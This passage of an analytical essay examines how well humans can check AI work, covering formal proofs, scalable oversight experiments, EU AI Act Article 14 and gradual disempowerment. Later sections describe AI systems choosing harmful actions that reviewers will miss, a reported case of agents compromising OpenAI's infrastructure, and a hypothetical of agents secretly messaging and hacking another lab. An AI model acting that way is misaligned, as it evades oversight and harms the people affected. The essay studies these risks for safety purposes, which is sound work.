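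Leike thinks the principle extends to less formal work, such as judging smartphones, employees and research papers. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet the two committees in the NeurIPS experiment agreed on 77 per cent of decisions, which he considers remarkably high.

That figure overstates the reviewers' ability, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. The reviewers clearly have some ability to judge papers, but this is weak evidence that 12 hours is enough to judge one.

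Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Checking gets harder if someone has hidden a flaw on purpose, and Leike suspects that rewriting a piece of code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it without running the code.

### Flaws that nobody thinks to look for

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such exceptions are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who, as he understands it, thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he researched an ordinary thing in his house in depth, such as his desk, fridge or water bottle, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects research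 delegated to AI to go wrong in a similar way, because people won't know what to pay attention to.

The discussion under his post adds harder cases. A reader can check a biology paper for suspicious statistics, but the paper often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether its result is true. In another case, 100 people each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part does. The product fails, and one of them wants to know whether his part caused the failure.

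Even a clear and objective test of a whole product can reveal almost nothing about one person's work. Suppose 100 people each make one part, each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and any faulty part makes the product fail. The product will then fail 63 per cent of the time, and learning that it failed raises the chance that a particular person's part was faulty only from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

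Some conclusions fail only when people apply them. A trial may correctly find that a drug helps healthy 40-year-olds, and a doctor may then give it to older patients whose other medicines make it dangerous. Rereading the trial wouldn't reveal the problem.

One commenter replies that Christiano's side claims only that judging a thing takes less effort than making one equally good. Wentworth's fridge may well have flaws he missed, but finding them would still be easier than building a better fridge. This seems right, and it means both men can be correct. It doesn't help the biologist much, though. If an analysis would take her ten years to produce and one year to check, she still can't check it within a week.

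A reviewer could refuse any analysis she can't follow and ask the system for a simpler one. Good code reviewers do this, as another commenter points out. But she would then reject some sound work because it is difficult, and she would still approve analyses that she wrongly thinks she has understood.

### Which work is easy to check?

How well a person can check something depends on how much effort or money the check takes, how long the result takes to arrive, and whether people would agree on it. A check can be easy in one of these respects and hard in another.

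| Work | Cost of checking | Wait | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorising a number | Almost nothing | A split second | Multiplication |
| A program with a complete test | Little, once the test exists | Seconds or minutes | The test |
| A forecast of next year's sales | Almost nothing | A year | The sales figures |
| A proof written for people | Much expert time | Months or years | Agreement among experts |
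| A finding in biology | A new experiment | Months | The new result, if the experiment is sound |
| The choice of a research question | Hard to estimate | Years, if ever | Opinion |

Work near the top hardly needs a human reviewer, because a computer can check it. AI should also improve fastest at this work, because developers can train a system by letting it try many answers and rewarding those that pass. This is why Wei considers the asymmetry important. The biologist will therefore probably be left with the work near the bottom, where her own judgment is also hardest to test.

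Some work can become easier to check. For example, mathematicians used to rely on experts to read a proof, but they can now rewrite the proof so that a computer can check every step.

### What a proof checker does

To check a proof by computer, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language such as Lean. A person or an AI system then writes the proof in the same language. The proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and already proven results. If an author fills a gap with the word "sorry", Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. Quartz (2026) reports that ten proofs OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such gaps.

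Formal proofs are the best case for people checking work they couldn't have produced. Once a proof checker accepts a proof, nobody has to trust its author or follow the argument, even if the proof is thousands of lines long and comes from a system that often makes mistakes.

But a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one she wanted. Suppose she asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If the definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number, the proof is easy, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept the proof because every step is valid, but it would show only that these even numbers are sums of two odd numbers. She should also check that nobody has added a convenient assumption as an axiom.

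OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, shows a subtler problem. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

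OpenAI published a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match. In Lemma 8.6, the paper claims a stronger result than the code proves, so the code can't guarantee that the paper's argument is right.

Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the method will read the paper, and may build on a step that nobody has verified.

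The next dispute was about the theorem itself. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, and that this was part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of physicists at first withheld the 1,147-page proof, then released the Lean code and later the full text. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit (2026) argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the prize problem's official description explicitly excludes.

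Woit, a fierce critic of the announcement, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills proof mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. His objection doesn't depend on finding a mistake in the proof. Checking the code against the claims is necessary, as the Navier–Stokes case shows, but it doesn't settle whether the claims amount to what OpenAI announced, which someone has to know the original problem well to judge.

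### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

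OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases only to clarify assumptions or update a citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

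The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that share is a poor estimate of the error rate, since nobody could have read the rest properly in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

Other mathematicians' reactions vary widely, and most are first impressions. Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard, who thinks the release began a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite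 problems and found it unintelligible.

Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field of number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean could eventually establish whether the other 29 are correct, but it can't identify which manuscripts are relevant to him.

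Some people are already using results that nobody has checked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, removed technical difficulties from his own work. He also doubts that anyone understands the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. If the proof is wrong, any work that relies on it will have to change too, as happened with the sign error.

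If 58 per cent of the 372 families have no formal proof, experts would still have to check about 216. At a month of expert time each, that would take roughly 18 years of work. OpenAI says the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so an expert would spend about 50 hours checking for every hour the AI spent producing. In Leike's NeurIPS example, by contrast, people spent about a hundredth as long reviewing a paper as writing it.

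Leike could fairly answer that people would have needed far longer than a month to solve these problems themselves. But they never had to check answers at this rate before, because other people couldn't produce them so fast. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, which would have let mathematicians start by asking which results are interesting.

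Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help reviewers estimate how often the model is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but false proof for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. Then 74 of the 374 published answers, about a fifth, would be wrong, even though the model rarely produced a false proof.

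### AI critics and debate

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers study scalable oversight, which means methods for helping people judge AI work that they couldn't judge unaided.

An AI critic can help by looking for flaws and explaining them to the reviewer. The biologist might never notice that the system had counted the same patients twice, but if a critic gives her the two row numbers, she can confirm it in a minute. Judging one specific complaint is usually much easier than judging the whole analysis.

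A result is harder to interpret when the critic finds nothing. Suppose 10 per cent of analyses are flawed and the critic never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80 per cent of flaws, an analysis it passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed. If it catches only 20 per cent, perhaps because it shares the first system's blind spots, the chance is still about 8 per cent.

AI critics also report errors in sound work. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether that reply is correct unless the critic can point to a particular step that she can check.

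Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to deal with this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One might claim that the biologist's analysis is sound, and the other that it wrongly excludes three outliers. The first replies that the instrument was faulty that day, and the second produces a maintenance log showing that it was working. The biologist then only has to read the log rather than find the weak point herself, because the opposing system has an incentive to find it for her.

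This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. That may not be the case when a false claim sounds simple and the correct reply takes a year's training to follow. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody really knew yet how well the proposals for scalable oversight worked, and wanted researchers to build prototypes and measure them.

### The problem of confirmation bias

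The measurements so far are discouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on questions that they mostly couldn't answer alone. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The researchers suspected that people who think an AI system is usually right will interpret its arguments in its favour.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned an OpenAI language model from 2023 for as long as they liked and could change their answers. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's best argument for both possible answers, a format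 that resembles a very short debate.

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time at first and 71 per cent after using the model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Each of the 192 participants saw one case in which the model's own answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, a detection rate of 37.5 per cent. The overall score implies that participants ended up wrong in about 18 per cent of the cases where the model was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, reviewers like these improve on a model only when it is wrong more than about 32 per cent of the time.

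Even that detection rate overstates how well participants could spot errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40, about a fifth of all the cases where its original answer was wrong, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Most of the rest were accidents or guesses.

Reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. The arguments seem to have made people trust the model less in general, which hurts when it is right. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

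In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the internet. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Some had guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. A reviewer who says she looked up an answer may therefore be more confident in it without having checked it effectively.

### What happens as the gap widens?

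An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, was more encouraging. People talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that part of the gain probably came from people knowing things that the model didn't. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. A good strategy seems to have been to give your own answer if you knew it and otherwise copy the model's.

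That strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answer to 10 per cent of the questions, and these are no easier or harder for the model than the rest. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the strategy gets 64 per cent of the answers right. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the strategy gets 95.5 per cent right, so the person's contribution falls from 4 percentage points to half a point. She knows as much as before, but the model now correctly answers most of the questions she can answer.

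A stronger AI adviser can also be more misleading. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. When the adviser was stronger, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate. The test is artificial, since real systems don't argue for the wrong answer half of the time, but it still suggests that a system's ability to persuade can grow faster than people's ability to resist it.

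Supporters of scalable oversight have several good replies. Recchia and colleagues tested very simple methods to set a baseline that better ones should beat. Their participants were not experts, and nobody pointed them to a specific flaw. In a proper debate, the organisers could hide which answer the system prefers, so the judge couldn't side with it out of habit.

Some evidence supports AI critics too. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found unaided. At that rate, a biologist who used to catch 40 per cent of flaws would catch 60 per cent. But Leike notes that the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were. He suggests that the reviewers may not have been very careful. The experiment shows that critics can help people notice flaws they are able to understand, but the disagreement is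 about flaws people can't understand.

These replies justify continuing research on debate and AI critics, but not yet relying on them. Before adopting either method, a laboratory should check that it works better than simply accepting the system's answer.

### If AI does the checking too

Even if critics and proof checkers become so good that people no longer catch anything these tools miss, a person could still decide what to ask for and confirm that the system had checked the right thing. In the August release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with generating the mathematical arguments, while the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness.

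Even this division of work may not last. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model behind the 722 manuscripts chose some of the questions itself, because they seem too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. AI is also starting to do the explaining. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into documents people could read.

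What is left for people to do depends partly on what they want from the work. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London quoted by 72news.ru, says that mathematics has always been about understanding why something is true as well as proving that it is. If that is the aim, an AI system can't complete the job without people, because they have to do the understanding. But a hospital that wants a working drug may not care whether anyone understands the proof behind it.

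The biologist can at least tell whether an analysis answers the question she meant to ask. An AI system could check this for her only if it knew what she meant, and she may not know this precisely herself. One example in the discussion under Wentworth's post is an AI system that gives a shopper a mathematical proof that one fridge is the best for him. A computer could check every step for him, but he still couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

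## If review no longer improves the work, what else is it for?

Suppose the biologist's laboratory finds that her reviews no longer improve its analyses, but take up her time and make the papers slightly worse. The laboratory might still want her signature, because catching errors is only one of the reasons people give for human review. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of EU law, also discusses two others: a person can take responsibility for a decision and can bring empathy to it. People also want a say in what AI systems do for them, and protection against systems that might pursue aims their users don't share.

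### Someone to answer for the decision

An AI system can't pay damages or fear punishment. Corrêa and colleagues write that legal liability is meant to compensate victims and deter harm, and that human oversight provides a person to hold liable.

But neither compensation nor deterrence requires a reviewer. If a flawed analysis harms a patient, the laboratory is better able to pay than the biologist who reviewed it. Penalties deter only people who could have acted differently, and a reviewer who can't find the flaws will sign the same analyses however severe the penalty.

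A reviewer may be blamed when an automated system fails, even if she had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming her protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened correctly to release pressure in the reactor but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get in because maintenance workers had accidentally left other valves closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than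 a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators made things worse by overruling an automatic system that was right. But the control room had given them false information, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

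The biologist could end up in a similar position. If 20 of 1,000 analyses are flawed and she catches 60 per cent of them, eight flawed analyses will go out with her signature even if she does her job as well as she can. If her manager then doubles her workload, more will go out, and the manager will have had more control over the increase than she did.

Accountability is a good reason to name the person who chose the system and decided how much checking to pay for, but it justifies keeping a reviewer only if she has the time, information and authority to change the result. Such a reviewer would probably also catch some errors, so the argument from accountability is not entirely separate from the one about accuracy.

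### The right to a human decision

A loan applicant may want a person to decide, even if an AI system would be more accurate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly recognises this by restricting important decisions about people that are based "solely on automated processing".

Corrêa and colleagues explain the value of a human decision with the example of a student who keeps getting poor marks. His teacher talks to him, learns that he has a learning disability or has to look after his siblings, and gives him more time or a different kind of test. Much of the benefit comes from asking, and an AI system could ask too. But the student may also care that another person has understood his situation before judging him, and a more accurate system wouldn't give him that.

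There are also decisions that almost nobody wants to give to a machine. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying he has never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He has also never heard anyone object to using AI to intercept incoming missiles, when there may be no time to ask a person. He finds the cases in between hard, such as a plane that seems to be coming to bomb South Korea.

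A right to a human decision doesn't require a person to review every case. Suppose a bank's system handles 10,000 loan applications and refuses 3,000. If one in twenty of the refused applicants asks for a person to decide, the bank's staff must decide 150 cases. Human review may also be unusually useful in these cases, because applicants know things about themselves that aren't in the system's data. But people who don't know about the right, or don't have time to use it, get no human decision.

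The person also has to be able to change the outcome. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title word for presenting a system as safe because it has a "human in the loop", without showing what the human does. The paper points out that some GDPR rights apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives a company a reason to add a person who approves everything. An applicant then gets no real human decision and may also lose the rights she would have had with no person involved.

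The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this loophole. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even if someone at the lender formally decides.

### Saying what you want

Even if an AI system is better than the biologist at every part of an analysis, it may still lack information about what she wants to find out. Gavenčiak couldn't decide where this case belongs in the scheme of human, cyborg and AI periods, because people would still be valuable even though AI did all the work better. Technology companies often describe the future this way. Axios quotes Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce, who wrote that people "aren't always rowing the boat" but are "very much steering the ship".

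Improvements in AI weaken this argument less than the one about accountability. If the biologist cares more about a drug's side effects than about how fast it works, there is no independent right answer that the system could be better at finding. Even if the system learned to predict her choices, they would still be hers to make, just as predicting how someone will vote doesn't give anyone the right to vote for them.

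It is a better argument for letting people set goals than for having them review the results. Still, people often find out what they want only when they see a result. The biologist might ask which of two drugs shrinks tumours faster and realise, on reading the answer, that she should have asked which one patients can tolerate. The analysis contains no error, so if she sends it back, a laboratory that measures her reviews may count this as a false rejection. Some of her recorded false rejections could therefore be useful.

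If preferences are the reason for keeping people involved, those people should often not be the professionals who do the reviewing now. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan doesn't know whether the patient would rather risk an unnecessary biopsy or a missed tumour. The patient may know, and she has to live with the result.

### Rare and deliberate harm

The case for review is different if an AI system might have aims that conflict with its users'. An accountant who plans to steal from his company may keep perfect books for years first, so his average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the company needs an auditor.

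The earlier formula for the value of a review can include such a risk. Suppose one action in 100,000 would cause 100 million dollars of damage, an expected loss of 1,000 dollars per action. Reviewing an action costs the biologist's laboratory 20 dollars for her time and about 10 for the sound work she spoils. Review is then worthwhile if she stops at least 3 per cent of the harmful actions, even if it makes ordinary work slightly worse.

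The reviewer's success in catching ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to whether she meets that standard, even though it looks easy to meet. Ordinary mistakes aren't selected to escape her notice, whereas a system trying to get a harmful action past her would choose one she was likely to miss. She could catch 60 per cent of ordinary mistakes and almost none of the harmful actions chosen in this way.

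Testing the system is also less reassuring than usual. By the rule Lijo uses, the laboratory could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100,000 actions are harmful only after checking about 300,000 and finding no harmful ones. Even then, a system that behaves well while people are checking might behave differently later.

A human reviewer's best hope of catching a harmful plan is that such plans usually take many steps. Suppose a plan takes 50 steps and a reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something wrong at each one. If these chances are independent, she has a 92 per cent chance of noticing something before the plan is complete, but only a 40 per cent chance within the first ten steps. In practice they aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands the first few steps will probably misunderstand the next few.

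### Catching a harmful plan in time

Agents already cause harm in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A hypothetical case illustrates which human checks might help.

Suppose the biologist's laboratory runs 500 agents that are supposed to work separately. They find a way to contact each other, exchange 30,000 messages and break into another laboratory's computers to get data for their analyses.

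Approving each message would be impractical, because reading them all at one minute each would take one person 500 hours. But nobody would have to read them to see that something was wrong, because agents that are supposed to work separately shouldn't be exchanging messages at all. An automatic alarm and a person with the authority to stop the agents might end the break-in early.

If the agents could reach each other only because someone had misconfigured the laboratory's network, human review would have been most useful for checking the network before the work began.

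The biologist's review of the finished analyses would probably help least. The stolen data might be sound and the analyses correct, so she could approve them without learning how the agents got the data.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. A system that analyses experiments in a biology laboratory normally wouldn't count as high-risk. The purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is broader than improving accuracy.

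According to the summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the developer must enable the person overseeing the system to understand what it can and can't do, watch for their own automation bias, interpret the output, reject or reverse a decision, and shut the system down. The organisation using the system has a separate duty under Article 26 to choose competent, trained people and give them enough authority.

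An organisation can give someone the power to override or stop a system by changing its software and rules, but it can't give her understanding or alertness that way. Bauer cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The study attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

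Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

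### False assurance

Requiring human review may be worse than not requiring it if people can't do it properly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies therefore give the public a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to front-line staff. The law then makes those staff a moral crumple zone, meaning that they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

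Experiments on human review provide considerable support for Green's first claim, though results vary widely between tasks. His claim about false security depends on whether requiring review changes which algorithms agencies adopt, and these experiments don't measure that.

Suppose officials working without an algorithm make 60 wrongful decisions a year. An algorithm would make 100, and reviewers would correct 20 of them. If the agency is going to use the algorithm anyway, requiring review reduces wrongful decisions from 100 to 80. But if the agency can get the algorithm accepted only by promising review, the requirement raises them from 60 to 80.

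The same requirement can therefore protect people from one agency and expose them to harm from another. The harm is less worrying if the algorithm is better than the officials it replaces. An algorithm that makes 30 wrongful decisions a year would be an improvement on officials who made more, even if its human reviewers did nothing. The objection about blame would remain, since a staff member could still have to answer for 30 decisions she had no realistic way to correct.

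Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its plans for human oversight work. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this case and given its approval. This would partly answer the concern about legitimacy, because people would have a say in the use of the system even if no official looked at each decision.

### Proving that oversight works

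Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it already goes further than the policies Green criticised. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that what matters under the GDPR is whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 requires effective oversight, so an official who approves everything wouldn't be enough. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to set a threshold for "effective" when nobody can say exactly what is safe enough.

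Bauer doubts that regulators could tell whether a system meets the standard. They can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person would notice a bad decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly notes that a company may log everything its system did and still have no record that could show whether a person was able to oversee a particular decision. A log might show that a manager approved a rejected job application at 10.42, for example, but not what she knew about the applicant or whether she could have decided otherwise.

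The most direct proof would be a test in which a company planted wrongful decisions among real ones, as airports plant images of weapons in baggage scans, and reported how many its staff corrected. It should also report how many sound decisions they wrongly changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats evaluation as part of effective oversight, which it says should reduce the risks that human intervention creates as well as those from AI. A test with planted mistakes would still be weak evidence of whether staff could catch harm that a system was trying to hide.

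Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes a financial test instead. A company that sells AI-produced work with human backup would promise to pay a fixed sum if the client can prove that the work failed. A company with a nominal reviewer would have to pay much more often than one whose staff can fix bad work, so clients could infer something about the quality of the oversight from the size of the sum.

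To compensate the client fully on average, the payment has to be at least the client's loss divided by the probability of proving a failure. If the client can prove 60 per cent of failures, the payment has to be about 1.7 times the loss. The client may check the work with an AI system built on the same model that produced it, and that system will share some of the model's mistakes. If this causes the client to miss a fifth of the failures it could otherwise prove, the probability falls to 48 per cent and the payment has to rise to about 2.1 times the loss.

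But the company has to be able to afford the payment, and courts may refuse to enforce one that is much larger than the loss. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to enforce a larger payment. His proposal is a theoretical model with no evidence yet from real contracts, but it puts the cost of bad oversight on the company that designed the oversight.

### Stopping the system

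The other reply to Green is to have people watch a system as it runs and intervene when something looks wrong, instead of approving each output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that this can protect people better than requiring human approval that has become a formality. Monitoring also avoids much of the harm reviewers do to sound work, since the person leaves most of it alone.

The reviewer still has to know when to intervene, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Automatic alarms can help, but she has to decide how to respond to them. How cautious she should be depends on what happens if she stops the system needlessly. If wrongly pausing a group of research agents costs $1,000 and failing to stop an attack costs $10 million, she should pause them whenever she thinks the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 10,000. She can apply that rule without understanding what the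 agents are doing.

At Three Mile Island, by contrast, shutting off the pumps was one of the most harmful things the operators could have done. The power to stop a system is most useful when stopping is safe, which is usually true of an experiment on a laboratory's own computers but not of a reactor or an aircraft. Designers can sometimes make stopping safe, for example by having an agent save its work and give up its access to outside systems when someone pauses it.

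An agent can also do serious damage before anyone reacts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore considers oversight planned in advance, and argues that it can meet the requirements of Article 14. In the biologist's laboratory, this might mean deciding before the work starts which files an agent may change, which systems it may contact and which actions it must leave to a person.

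It is less clear who should make these decisions. Article 14 places duties on the developer, while Article 26 requires the organisation using the agent to assign people to oversee it. The developer knows more about what the agent might do, but the laboratory knows which samples and records it couldn't replace. If each expects the other to set the limits, the biologist may be the only person named on the result.

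## Would competition remove the reviewers, and would people lose control?

The biologist's laboratory may keep human review to stay in control. A rival that drops it could deliver analyses sooner and charge less, and the laboratory might have to drop review too or lose its customers. Some fear that this pressure will remove people from decisions throughout the economy and government.

### Why being needed matters

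Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. People also steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from doing the work. About 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, so companies mostly sell to customers who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, as well as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

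States that live on oil revenue suggest what happens when this need weakens. They depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

The table sets out the argument in steps, with what each step assumes about human review.

| Step | What it assumes about human review |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work | Nothing |
| AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for most of that work | Nothing |
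| Companies that keep strict human checks lose ground | The checks cost a company more than they save it |
| Most other companies drop their checks too | The same |
| Institutions need hardly any human work | Review is almost worthless, even where mistakes are most expensive |
| People lose most of their influence | Nothing more, if influence depends on being needed |

Competition can therefore remove many reviewers who still improve the work. With the biologist's original numbers and a 2 per cent error rate, her review improves the work by less than her time costs, so a competitive laboratory would drop it. But if a missed flaw cost the laboratory 100,000 dollars, her review would easily pay for itself, and a laboratory that dropped it would lose money. Institutions would need almost nobody only if reviewers became useless even where missed flaws are that expensive.

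Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work eventually, so they think competition could remove human reviewers. People might lose a good deal of influence before then. A few irreplaceable reviewers would have plenty of bargaining power, but everyone else would not share it.

Speed adds to the pressure to remove reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who suggest that automated companies may prefer to trade with each other because they can complete deals faster. A laboratory that takes a day to approve an order might then lose suppliers as well as customers.

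In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer, but their share of income and their say in economic decisions shrink towards zero. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. A government could tax the profits from AI and share them out, but its citizens would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed them.

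None of this requires an AI system to seize power or disobey anyone. Paul Christiano made a related argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought a sudden takeover was unlikely, but feared that machine learning would make us much better at getting what we can measure. A company can easily measure whether customers keep using its product, for example, but not whether the product is good for them. Christiano also worried that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on that.

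### Does influence depend on being needed?

Being needed may give people less influence than the first step of the argument assumes. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. The government needed citizens' work and taxes throughout that period.

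The prospect of people losing control is no less worrying if citizens already have little influence. They would have less to lose, but they would also be less able to stop companies and governments from handing decisions to AI.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. People who want to keep their influence may therefore do best to secure it in law while companies and governments still need them. Kulveit and Hadshar gave similar advice about the cyborg period.

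### Cheap to make, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, show how companies might stop checking AI's work even though people could still find serious mistakes in it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Automating a task costs less as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which grow much more slowly.

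In the simplest version of their model, tasks run from *i* = 0, the easiest to automate, to *i* = 1, the hardest, and

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* · *t* / *S*

*K* is the computing power and knowledge available to the AI, *w* is the human wage, *t* is the time before a mistake in the task is discovered, and *S* is the reviewers' stock of experience. A company automates a task if doing so costs less than *w*. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than *B*, the most it will pay for verification.

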